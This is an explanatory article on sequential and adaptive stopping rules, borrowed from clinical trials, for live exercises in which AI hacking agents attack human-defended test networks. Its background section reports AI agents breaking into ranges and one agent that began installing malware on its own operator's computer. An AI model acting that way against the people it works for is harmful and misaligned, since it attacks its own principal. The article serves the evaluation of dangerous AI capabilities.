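# Sequential and adaptive stopping designs for live AI intrusion exercises

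## What is a live AI intrusion exercise, and why would anyone stop one early?

A live AI intrusion exercise is a planned series of matches in which an AI agent attacks a test network while human defenders guard it in real time. Each match is one attack attempt against one staffed defence, and ends in a win or a loss for the attacker. The agent is a language model with hacking tools. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next step, with little or no human help. Evaluators hold these exercises to learn how often the agent gets in when people are watching for it and can respond.

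Matches take up experts' time, so evaluators never hold many. An evaluator who has planned seventeen may wonder after nine whether the other eight are worth holding. Medical researchers have faced the same question for decades, because every extra patient in a trial costs money and may receive the worse treatment. Most rules for stopping early come from their work.

### One match from start to finish

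The organisers first build a network to attack. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network named The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnets. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours or so for it. The Last Ones has no defenders, but in a match a defending team watches the alerts from a network of this kind.

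Cyber exercises name their teams by colour. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and several other teams run the event. At one American student competition, described in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), a black team built and ran the network, while gold and white teams handled scoring and logistics. An orange team gave the defenders business tasks to complete while under attack. These tasks matter because a blue team could otherwise stay safe by disconnecting everything.

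Suppose the referee tells the agent to copy a marked file from the finance server within eight hours. The agent gets a starting point on the network, and the defenders get their monitoring tools. The agent looks for machines, tries default passwords and moves from one system to the next. The defenders change passwords, cut suspicious connections and restore whatever has gone down. Both sides also mislead each other. At the event qweary describes, the attackers left an obvious rogue account on one team's machines, hoping the defenders would remove it and feel falsely secure, and hid their more useful backdoors elsewhere. The match ends when the agent has the file or the time runs out.

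Most real exercises score with points. At the British military exercise Defence Cyber Marvel, referees weigh system availability, attack detection, incident reporting and restoration, according to Garside in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*. Recording only a win or loss discards much of this detail, because an agent that fails at the last of 32 steps counts the same as one that the defenders lock out in the first minute. But it gives the evaluator a success rate, which is easy to interpret and mathematically simple. The referee has to write down what counts as a win before the first match, including, for example, whether the defenders win if they take the finance server offline for six of the eight hours.

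### Why matches are few

Most tests of AI hacking leave out the defenders. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that its ranges (simulated networks) lack "active defenders and defensive tooling, and alert penalties", which penalize the agent for setting off an alarm. The institute has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. No security team was watching those runs either, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

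Intrusion tests without defenders are cheap to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, and Thesis9 reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute plotted most models' average progress over ten runs, at roughly $85 a run for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If ten runs leave the result uncertain, a hundred more at that price cost about $8,500, and nobody has to give up a working week. An evaluator in that position gains little from a stopping rule.

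In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue from their tests at the research organisation RAND that evaluations probably now need active defenders, because agents are outgrowing passive targets. Such tests, they add, are "significantly more complex and expensive to construct", and the outcome depends on how good the defenders are. Even very large exercises have few separate defending teams. Locked Shields 2026, organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, had more than 4,000 specialists in 16 teams, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. An exercise with 17 matches and a new defending team for each would need one more team than Locked Shields had.

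Software can partly replace human defenders in these exercises. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* proposes networks with AI defenders that harden machines, watch for intruders and respond immediately. In the scenarios tested, these defenders cut the attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, so an active defence affects the result. Such exercises are easy to repeat, but they measure success against software. An evaluator who wants to know how attackers fare against staffed security teams still needs to include those teams.

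### AI in the exercises of 2026

Several large exercises in 2026 included AI. Their organisers wanted to train people or rank teams, and made choices that would ruin a measurement.

Defence Cyber Marvel ran for five days, from 9 to 13 February, with over 2,500 people from 29 countries, up to 40 teams and more than 5,000 virtual systems. AI served as an assistant. Defenders asked it to explain alerts, attackers consulted an agent that had information on their playbooks and the range's known weaknesses, and referees used another to compare teams' reports with the scoring criteria. Garside, whose company Elastic supplied the defenders' security software, says Elastic deliberately weakened it by turning off automatic blocking and the memory scanning that would have found most of the attackers' implants. Elastic gave the defenders the full product towards the end, once the attackers had a strong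 foothold. This is sensible for training, but in a measurement it would mean that the attackers' chance of success changed partway through.

AI agents did attack student defenders at the regional finals of the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (WRCCDC), on 27 and 28 March. Eight university teams and one team made up of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended, against about 30 attackers. qweary had built an attack system, Swarnam, in which several Claude agents work on whatever target a human operator names, with as much freedom as the operator allows. Four of eight student volunteers on the attacking side used Swarnam and four did not. That looks a little like an experiment, but the details spoil it:

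- The connection that logged the agents' activity gave trouble on the first day, and one session refused all attack work until its operator restarted it.
- The red team's leader raised or lowered the pressure on particular defending teams as the event went on.
- After the first day, the scorers told attackers to stop submitting findings unless they had something new, creative or especially damaging.

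qweary submitted over 30 findings on the first day, against 5 to 10 per event before Swarnam. That is a striking jump, though it is one participant's account of their own tool.

The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes the national final a month later, in which professional attackers spent two days directing AI agents against ten student teams and one all-AI team. One agent found a default password, broke into a defended machine and passed the password to other agents while its operator was at lunch. Another began installing malware on its own operator's computer. The operators controlled their agents closely, so these matches tested a person with agents, and an agent alone might have done much better or much worse. Attackers in this competition also don't always press every team equally hard. Anthropic's *Claude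 is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) acknowledges that attackers went easier on its AI team than on the human teams in the eight-hour WRCCDC qualifier of 2025.

At Crossed Swords, which NATO's Tallinn centre also runs, the participants made the agents themselves. They used Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models, to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence*, 2026). The active phase ran from 2 to 6 November and drew more than 250 people from over 40 countries (Teige, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, 2026). The stated aim of the series is to improve the skills of commanders and specialists, as Dall and Hladky write in *Exercise Crossed Swords* about the 2025 edition, which they directed.

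The Russian series Standoff came closest to the length of a single match. In one event, reported on 9 October by its organiser, the security company Positive Technologies, corporate and government teams spent eight hours investigating attacks and working out which came from people and which from AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, writes that the scoring took account of likely damage to the business. An automated investigation system worked alongside the human teams, but the organisers published no comparable score for it. Antipov also gives totals for Standoff 17, a larger battle in June, in which 23 attacking teams caused 245 critical events. The Standoff 365 timetable shows that it ran for three ten-hour days and a shorter final day. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

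### A running example: 17 matches

An exercise built for measurement might have the staff for at most 17 matches, each with the same AI attacker and a comparable defence. The evaluators want to know about the attacker's true success rate, which is the share of matches it would win if the exercise could go on for ever.

The evaluators choose two success rates as reference values. Their claim will be about the threshold rate, 20%. The concern level, 50%, is a higher rate that the exercise should be likely to detect if the AI really succeeds that often. Both numbers are illustrative, and a bank and an army might pick different ones. From the results, the evaluators may be able to make a rule-in claim, that the AI's success rate is above 20%, or a rule-out claim, that it is below 20%. They may also be unable to make either claim.

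The simplest plan is a fixed test: play all 17 matches, count the attacker's wins, and make the rule-in claim if there are 7 or more. Seven wins in 17 is 41%, which may look like an oddly high bar for a claim about 20%. The reason is luck. An attacker with a true rate of exactly 20% wins 3.4 matches out of 17 on average, but it will sometimes win 5 or 6. If every match has the same chance of success and no match affects another, the binomial formula gives the probability that it wins 7 or more:

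P(7 or more wins) = Σ C(17, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(17−k), summed over k from 7 to 17, ≈ 0.038

Here C(17, k) is the number of ways to place k wins among 17 matches. The result, 3.8%, is the test's highest possible false-alarm rate. A false alarm is a rule-in claim made when the true rate is at or below the threshold, and lower true rates make 7 wins less likely. If the evaluators made the claim at 6 wins instead, the false-alarm rate would rise to 10.6%, above the 5% that researchers usually allow.

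The opposite mistake is a miss, where the attacker's true win rate is at the concern level of 50% but the evaluators don't make the rule-in claim. An attacker with that win rate wins 6 or fewer matches about 17% of the time. The test's power is one minus that, or 83%.

| True success rate | Chance of 7 or more wins in 17 | Chance of no wins in 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 17% |
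| 20% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 35% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 83% | under 0.1% |

The last column covers the rule-out claim, which is much harder to support. An attacker with a true win rate of 20% wins at most one of 17 matches about 12% of the time, so evaluators who want to keep the risk of a wrong rule-out claim under 5% need the defender to win all 17. Even an AI with a true win rate of only 5% would lose all 17 less than half the time.

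A failure to rule in is therefore weak evidence of safety. An attacker that wins 35% of its matches, well above the threshold, is not ruled in 62% of the time. Five wins in 17 matches supports neither a rule-in nor a rule-out claim, so an honest write-up would leave the question open.

### Which mistake is worse?

The fixed test has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm and a 17% chance of a miss. Drug trials usually also limit false alarms more strictly than misses, because a false alarm can put a useless medicine on the market. That priority can easily be wrong when testing for a dangerous capability.

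Suppose a developer will release a model unless the exercise produces a rule-in claim. A miss then means releasing a model that beats staffed defences half the time. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, the mistake is permanent because, as the AI Security Institute points out, people can remove the safeguards and run copies that no one can monitor. The evaluator might therefore make the rule-in claim at 6 wins, which cuts the miss rate to about 7% but causes more false alarms. Or the developer could release only after a rule-out claim, which would hold back many harmless models.

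If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch how people use it and withdraw access later, which can limit any damage from a miss. False alarms then matter more. The Star reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations because it might help malicious hackers. A similar restriction based on a false alarm would keep a useful tool from defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be strengthening defence too. Whoever makes the decision should therefore set the two error limits before the first match.

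### What an evaluator could change along the way

The fixed test can waste matches. If the attacker wins the first 7, the other 10 cannot change the verdict. The same is true once the attacker has lost 11, because 7 wins are then out of reach. Most records are less clear-cut, but after 5 wins in 6 matches the evaluators will feel fairly sure of the answer and still have 11 more defending teams to recruit. Delay is also a problem because results about AI go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a range that its successors then solved in every completed run.

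An adaptive design lets evaluators act on results during the exercise, under rules they wrote beforehand. They may change when to stop, by taking interim looks at the results before the last planned match. They may change what to conclude on stopping, because 5 wins in 6 matches is different evidence from 7 wins in 17, and a cut-off that suits one length of exercise will not suit another. They may also change which match comes next, such as by sending the agent against a stronger team after a run of easy wins. Each of these changes alters the error rates, and the 3.8% and 83% above hold only if evaluators play all 17 matches as planned or stop when the verdict can no longer change. Those figures also assume that every match is alike, which is a strong assumption because defenders learn and get tired.

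## How can evaluators look at the results early without raising the false-alarm rate?

In the fixed test of the running example, the evaluators count the attacker's wins once, after match 17, and the false-alarm rate is 3.8%. Suppose they instead run an ordinary significance test on the results so far after every match, and make the rule-in claim the first time the result passes at the 5% level. They will then wrongly rule in an attacker with a true win rate of 20% about 10.6% of the time.

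Each of those tests is valid on its own. But the evaluators test again after every match and stop at the first positive result, so each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How the error builds up

To run the ordinary exact test, the evaluators calculate the probability that an attacker with a true win rate of 20% would win at least as many matches as this one has. They make the claim if that probability is 5% or less. After two matches, the claim requires two wins, which have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Three wins are enough up to match 4, four up to match 7, five up to match 10, six up to match 14 and seven up to match 17.

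Adding up the separate error rates would give far too high a total, because a lucky attacker often passes several tests in a row. The right method follows only the exercises that are still running. Let f(n, k) be the probability that the exercise has not stopped before match n and that the attacker has k wins after it. Then

f(n, k) = 0.8 × f(n−1, k) + 0.2 × f(n−1, k−1)

Whenever k reaches the cut-off for match n, that probability leaves the calculation and joins the false-alarm total.

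After two matches, the attacker has no wins with probability 64%, one win with probability 32% and two wins with probability 4%. Two wins at that point stop the exercise, so the total false-alarm probability starts at 4%. The exercise continues with two wins after match 3 if the attacker won one of the first two matches and then the third, which has probability 0.32 × 0.2 = 6.4%. A third win in match 4 then stops the exercise and adds 0.064 × 0.2 = 1.28%, bringing the total to 5.28%, which is above 5%.

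| Match | Wins needed | False-alarm total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 5.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 8.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 9.8% |
| 17 | 7 | 10.6% |

Looking at the results early raises power from 83% to 88% and lets many exercises end sooner. But the fixed test with a cut-off of 6 wins has the same false-alarm rate and about 93% power, so it is the better choice if the aim is only to increase power.

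In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated looks raise the false-positive rate for binary, normal and exponential data, with exact results for the binary case. For normally distributed data and a two-sided 5% test, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% with five equally spaced looks and 19% with ten. It keeps rising with more looks, and approaches certainty as their number grows without limit.

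Simulation gives the same answers more slowly. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes an attempt to reproduce the 1969 binary results with 10,000 simulated experiments, which took 30 to 60 minutes on a laptop. Nearly all the values agreed to the first significant figure. For 17 matches, the recursion above can be done in a spreadsheet in a few minutes.

Evaluators can set a stricter significance threshold for each look. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that with ten looks, testing at 1.07% each time brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also wanted researchers to write the number and timing of their looks into the trial's protocol. Both steps are necessary because the 1.07% threshold is calculated for ten looks, and an evaluator who adds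 an eleventh at the same threshold because the tenth was close raises the overall rate above 5%.

### Stopping when the verdict is settled

One way to stop early without raising the error rates is curtailment, which means ending the fixed test at the attacker's 7th win or 11th loss, when the verdict is settled.

Under this rule, stopping early never changes the verdict that would have been reached after all 17 matches, so the false-alarm rate and the power stay the same. Evaluators can therefore check the results after every match without correcting the cut-offs.

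The expected length comes from adding up, for each match, the chance that the exercise is still running when it is due:

expected matches = Σ P(at most 6 wins and at most 10 losses after n matches), summed over n from 0 to 16

With curtailment, the exercise takes 13.6 matches on average if the true rate is 20% and 13.25 if it is 50%, saving between three and four of the 17 matches. It reaches the last match only 5.5% of the time at a true rate of 20%, and 12% of the time at 50%. The exercise is even shorter with a weak attacker. At a true rate of 5%, the eleventh loss comes after 11.6 matches on average.

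Stopping early does have a drawback if the evaluators also hope to make a rule-out claim. The curtailed test ends after 11 straight losses, but an attacker with a true rate of 20% would lose its first 11 matches 8.6% of the time, so this is too little evidence that the rate is below 20%. Fourteen straight losses would be enough, since 0.8^14 is 4.4%. The evaluators could therefore specify beforehand that if the attacker loses its first 11 matches, play continues until it wins one or has lost 14. At a true rate of 20%, this exception adds about 0.2 matches on average. At 5%, it adds 1.6, and the evaluators can make the rule-out claim 49% of the time.

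Under curtailment, evaluators can't stop early when the results are convincing but the remaining matches could still change the verdict. An attacker that has won 5 of its first 6 matches could, in principle, lose the other 11.

### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

To stop on convincing evidence, evaluators have to accept some risk of a false alarm at each look and keep the total risk within the limit. Clinical trial statisticians usually do this with a group-sequential design, which has a few planned looks, each after a new group of patients. Two sets of cut-offs from the 1970s are still standard.

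Both use a standardised score, which measures how far the number of wins is above what the threshold rate would predict. After n matches with S wins,

Z = (S − 0.2n) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × n)

The numerator is the surplus of wins, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In a large fixed-size test at the 5% level, the evaluators would make the claim if Z were at least 1.645.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that researchers use the same, higher cut-off at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the cut-off start very high and fall. With K equally spaced looks, the rules for stopping at look k are

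Pocock: Z ≥ C

O'Brien–Fleming: Z ≥ B × √(K/k)

C and B are constants that depend on K and on the error limit. Statisticians find them with the same kind of recursion as before, using integrals in place of sums. These are the values for a one-sided 5% test, the kind that the running example uses:

| Looks | Pocock, at every look | O'Brien–Fleming, in order | Error risked at first look: Pocock | Error risked at first look: O'Brien–Fleming |
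|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.37, 1.68 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.96, 2.09, 1.71 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 2.12 | 3.92, 2.77, 2.26, 1.96, 1.75 | 1.7% | under 0.01% |

(Published tables often assume a two-sided 5% test, and their values are higher. Pocock's cut-off for five looks is then 2.41.)

Most of what people like and dislike about each rule comes from its first-look error, shown in the table columns. With three looks, Pocock's rule uses almost half of the 5% at the first one, so a strong attacker may end the exercise quickly. But if the exercise runs to its last match, the score must reach 1.99, and a result of 1.8 fails even though it would have passed an ordinary fixed test. Evaluators would find that hard to explain to anyone who sees only the final record.

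O'Brien and Fleming's rule almost never stops an exercise at the first look. Its last cut-off, 1.71, is close to the ordinary one, so evaluators lose very little by looking early. The rule suits evaluators who want to stop early only for overwhelming results. Its weakness for an exercise with scarce defending teams is that most of the early looks are unlikely to save anything.

### When the timetable slips

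The constants above assume that the number of looks is known and the looks are evenly spaced. Live exercises may not meet these assumptions, because a defending team may drop out at short notice or the committee that reviews results may be available only on certain days.

In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the list of cut-offs with a curve called an alpha-spending function (alpha is the usual symbol for the false-alarm limit). The curve sets the total false-alarm risk allowed by each stage of the exercise, rising from zero at the start to 5% at the end. At each look, the evaluators subtract the risk used at earlier looks from the total allowed so far, then set the cut-off so that the new look adds no more than the remainder.

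The position along the curve is the information fraction, t, which is the share of the planned evidence already collected. If every match is alike, t is the number of matches played divided by 17. But in a cancer trial that measures survival, the evidence comes mainly from deaths, so a trial may have enrolled all its patients and still have a low information fraction. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, describes interim looks as common in such trials while patients are still joining.

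Two popular curves roughly imitate the older boundaries. For a 5% limit they are

O'Brien–Fleming type: allowed(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Pocock type: allowed(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With looks after matches 6, 12 and 17, the curves give these totals:

| Matches played | Information fraction | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.10% | 2.4% |
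| 12 | 0.71 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 17 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

If a scheduling problem moves the first look to after match 7, the evaluators use t = 7/17. The first allowance becomes 0.23% for the O'Brien–Fleming type and 2.7% for the Pocock type, and the total limit stays at 5%.

Evaluators may not change the timing of a look because of the results. If they hear that the attacker has succeeded several times in a row and bring the look forward, the false-alarm calculation no longer holds. For the same reason, they must fix the planned maximum, because the fraction 6/17 is meaningless if the maximum might later change from 17 to 25. Rules that drop the schedule need a different kind of evidence measure, which a later section explains.

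### Why 17 matches need exact cut-offs

The Z scores assume that the number of wins, suitably scaled, approximately follows a normal distribution. This is usually true in trials with thousands of patients, but it can be badly wrong with a handful of matches and a threshold rate of 20%, because the distribution is lopsided and the count can only change by whole wins.

If an attacker wins its first match, its Z score is (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. That is above 1.645, so the normal test would support a rule-in claim after one match, even though an attacker with a true win rate of 20% wins its first match 20% of the time. Three wins in six matches give a Z score of 1.84. Under the normal approximation, an attacker with a 20% win rate has a 3.3% chance of doing at least that well, but the true chance is 9.9%.

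Stricter cut-offs remove most of the increase in false alarms caused by early looks, but not all of it. Pocock's cut-off of 1.99 for three looks requires 4 wins after 6 matches, 6 after 12 or 7 after 17. That design's exact false-alarm rate is 5.1%, slightly above the intended limit.

The remedy is to forget Z and work with the wins directly. The evaluators take the recursion from the beginning of this section, choose whole-number cut-offs, and check what each one spends. For the O'Brien–Fleming type of curve the steps are:

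1. After 6 matches the allowance is 0.10%. Five or more wins have a probability of 0.16%, which is too much, so the attacker needs all 6.
2. After 12 matches the total allowance is 1.97%. A cut-off of 6 wins brings the total to 1.94%, which just fits.
3. After 17 matches the limit is 5%. A cut-off of 7 wins brings the total to 4.3%. A cut-off of 6 would go well over.

Because wins are whole numbers, the cut-offs can't always be set to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With the Pocock type of curve, the first two cut-offs are 4 wins after 6 matches and 6 after 12. A final cut-off of 7 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. An evaluator who holds strictly to the 5% limit therefore has to require 8 wins, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.4% but also lowers the power from 85% to 75%.

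Evaluators don't have to follow either curve. They can look after every match and try out cut-offs until the recursion gives a total false-alarm rate they accept. For example, they could make the claim as soon as the attacker has 4 wins within 5 matches, 5 within 8, 6 within 12 or 7 within 17. This rule has a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The impatient evaluators at the start of this section also looked after every match, but they would have stopped after two wins out of two.

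In this comparison, every design also stops as soon as its verdict is settled:

| Design | Wins needed for the rule-in claim | False-alarm rate | Power | Expected matches at 20% | Expected matches at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test with curtailment | 7 within 17 | 3.8% | 83% | 13.61 | 13.25 |
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 6 within 12, 7 within 17 | 4.3% | 84% | 13.54 | 12.04 |
| Pocock type | 4 within 6, 6 within 12, 8 within 17 | 3.4% | 75% | 12.24 | 10.54 |
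| Cut-offs for every match | 4 within 5, 5 within 8, 6 within 12, 7 within 17 | 4.8% | 84% | 13.45 | 10.87 |

The last design looks like the best choice when the attacker is at the concern level. It saves about six of the 17 matches and has slightly more power than the fixed test, though its false-alarm rate is also closer to the 5% limit. When the attacker is at 20%, it saves little beyond what curtailment saves, because it adds stopping points only for attackers that are winning. Shortening an unpromising exercise requires a futility stop, which the next section covers.

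These figures hold only if evaluators know each result before the next match starts. If three matches run at the same time, evaluators cannot check the results after each one, so a design with a few looks is more realistic.

### Letting a computer find the best design

Trial and error finds a decent stopping boundary, but for binary outcomes a computer can find the best one because the problem is small. If a record is the number of matches played and the number won, an exercise of 17 matches has only 170 possible records once play begins.

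For each record, the designer has to decide whether the exercise ends there with a rule-in claim, ends there without one, or goes on. The number of different orders of wins and losses that go each way must add up:

claim(n, k) + end(n, k) + go(n, k) = go(n−1, k) + go(n−1, k−1)

The false-alarm rate is then the sum of claim(n, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k) over all records. Power is the same sum with 0.5 in place of both 0.2 and 0.8. The expected number of matches is a sum of the same kind. Minimising one such sum while keeping others within limits is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The solution may be to stop only some of the time at a borderline record, which would leave the decision about whether a model is dangerous partly to chance. A designer who dislikes that can require a definite decision at each record.

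In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) credit Silva and co-workers with reducing the binary case to a linear program in 2020. That reduction fails for outcomes on a continuous scale, so Ham, Jasin and Zhao simulate many possible trials, some with no effect and some with the effect the researcher wants to detect. A solver then finds the cut-offs that minimize the average trial length while keeping both error rates within their limits in the simulated trials. With enough simulations, the true error rates will very probably be close to those limits. This method could be useful for exercises that score points, as most real ones do, if someone can simulate plausible scores.

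In tests, the optimised designs needed 5–10% fewer observations on average than the Pocock and Lan–DeMets designs, and 25–35% fewer than O'Brien–Fleming. The best designs typically used much of the error limit early. For an exercise that averages 11 matches, a further 5–10% reduction saves about one match at most, so most of the gain comes from dropping a very cautious boundary such as O'Brien–Fleming.

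The result also depends on Ham and colleagues' choice to minimise the average length when the effect is real, which in the running example means when the attacker is at the concern level. Their objective doesn't account for the length of an exercise with a weak attacker, or for the value of a longer record. Four wins in five matches may satisfy the error limit, but five matches involve at most five defending teams, and a sceptical developer will ask about the others.

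### What drug regulators expect

AI evaluators have no rulebook for this, but drug companies have a draft, E20, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common standards. The ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025).

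E20 still appears to be a draft, and the FDA labels its version "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that the only guideline members adopted as final at the June 2026 ICH Assembly was an annex on good clinical practice. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that when the Assembly met again on 17 and 18 November, it adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things", but the report does not mention E20. The European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still invites input.

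The draft covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial began. They should write down how many interim looks they will take and when, what they may change, the rule they expect to follow, and how they will analyse the results. They should also justify using an adaptive design by comparing its power and expected length with those of other designs, including one with no interim looks. The table above makes a small comparison of this kind between four designs.

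The draft does not prefer a particular boundary or discuss specific statistical methods for controlling error. Researchers who may stop early for a positive result must set the rule in advance so that the total false-positive rate stays within its limit. The FDA text warns that ignoring an adaptation can more than double that rate, using an example where researchers change a trial's size after seeing the estimated effect. The impatient evaluators nearly tripled their false-positive rate. The draft allows some movement in the timing of looks, which alpha spending provides. It discourages very early looks because a short trial gives little information about safety or particular groups of patients, and because rules for early success usually require highly persuasive results. Ham and colleagues found that optimal designs spend their error early, but they wanted short trials, while regulators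 also want to learn other things from a trial.

The part on integrity may be the most useful for live exercises. People who know the running results may behave differently, in ways that can't be predicted or corrected for. The draft therefore recommends showing the interim results to an independent committee but not to the company, the investigators or the patients. Even the decision to continue can reveal something about the results. In the design with cut-offs for every match, anyone who knows the rule and sees match 6 go ahead can work out that the attacker has at most 3 wins. A defending team might then relax, or a developer might adjust the agent. The draft's remedies include keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document and telling each site only what it needs to know.

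Defenders will know how their own match ended, just as patients in some trials know which drug they are taking. The draft still strongly recommends hiding the combined results in those trials. An exercise could do the same fairly easily by having one referee, with no other role, keep the tally and tell the organisers only whether to hold the next match. Afterwards, the evaluators should compare the matches before and after each look for unexpected changes, though with 6 matches on one side and 11 on the other, they would notice only a large change.

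Results may also arrive after the decision to stop. If the fourth win comes in match 5 while match 6 is under way, the decision to stop is based on 5 matches, but the final data will cover 6. Under the draft, a company in that position reports the analysis both with and without the late results, and investigates any meaningful difference between the two.

The drug industry's response to the draft is mixed. ACRO, a trade body for contract research firms, welcomed it in comments that appear in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 guideline*, and said the lack of an international standard had held back new designs. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports complaints from companies and European industry groups that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying a conventional one. For a 17-match exercise, the statistical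 part of that effort is small, since one spreadsheet gives the error rates and expected length of every design in the table. Keeping the score secret from people working in the same building for a week is likely to be harder.

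## When should an exercise stop because it is unlikely to show anything?

The cut-offs in the last section shorten exercises most when the attacker is strong. For weak attackers, evaluators can add a futility stop, which ends the exercise when the remaining matches are unlikely to produce a rule-in claim. Curtailment is the extreme case, where the claim has become impossible.

In the running example, the evaluators could look at the results after 8 matches and stop if the attacker has won at most one. An attacker with a true rate of 20% does that badly about half the time:

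P(0 or 1 win in 8) = 0.8^8 + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8^7 ≈ 0.503

An attacker at the concern level of 50% does that badly only 3.5% of the time, and would usually have fallen short of 7 wins anyway. With 1 win after 8 matches, it needs 6 wins in the last 9, which it manages 25.4% of the time. With no wins it needs 7, which it manages 9.0% of the time. The power lost is therefore

(8/256) × 25.4% + (1/256) × 9.0% ≈ 0.8 percentage points

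This stop lowers power from 83.4% to 82.6% and shortens the average exercise from 13.6 matches to 11.3 when the true rate is 20%. Evaluators can also add it to the cut-offs for every match, and the exercise then averages about 11 matches whether the true rate is 20% or 50%.

Other futility rules make different trades. All the designs below also stop when the verdict is settled:

| Stop for futility if the attacker has | Chance of this stop at 20% | Chance of this stop at 50% | Power | Expected matches at 20% |
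|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no futility rule) | – | – | 83.4% | 13.6 |
| no wins in 4 | 41% | 6.3% | 80.3% | 10.0 |
| at most 1 win in 8 | 50% | 3.5% | 82.6% | 11.3 |
| at most 2 wins in 9 | 74% | 9.0% | 80.6% | 10.6 |
| at most 2 wins in 8 | 80% | 14.5% | 77.1% | 9.5 |

### How likely is a claim from here?

The 25.4% above is a conditional power. This is the probability of ending with a claim, given the results so far and an assumed success rate for the remaining matches. After n matches with S wins, it is

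conditional power = P(at least 7 − S wins in the other 17 − n matches, at the assumed rate)

The result depends heavily on the assumed win rate. For an attacker that has won 1 of 8 matches, the result is 25% at the concern level, 0.3% at the threshold rate and 0.02% if the attacker keeps winning one match in eight.

Predictive probability avoids having to pick one rate. The evaluators start with a prior, which describes how plausible they find each possible rate before the first match. They update it with the results and average the conditional power over the updated distribution. Sambucini (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials*, gives the general formula for win-or-lose data. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible at the start, and 1 win in 8, it reduces to

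P(y wins in the last 9) = (y + 1) × C(16 − y, 7) / C(18, 9)

Adding this up for y from 6 to 9 gives 1,210/48,620, or 2.5%.

| Wins after 8 matches | Conditional power at 50% | Conditional power at 20% | Conditional power at the current rate | Predictive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 9% | 45% | 50% |

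Conditional power at 50% is ten times the predictive probability for the same record because it assumes a strong attacker, even though the attacker has just lost 7 matches out of 8. Predictive probability takes those losses into account. An attacker with a true win rate of 20% is about 11 times as likely to win exactly 1 match in 8 as one with a rate of 50%, so rates near 50% get little weight in the average. They still get enough weight to keep the predictive probability well above 0.3%.

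The choice between conditional power and predictive probability can change whether an exercise stops. After 1 win in 8, evaluators who stop when conditional power at the concern level is 20% or less, a common limit, would continue, while those who stop when predictive probability is below 5% would end the exercise. The two measures differ even more after four straight losses, when conditional power assuming a 50% win rate is still 50% but predictive probability is already down to 5.4%.

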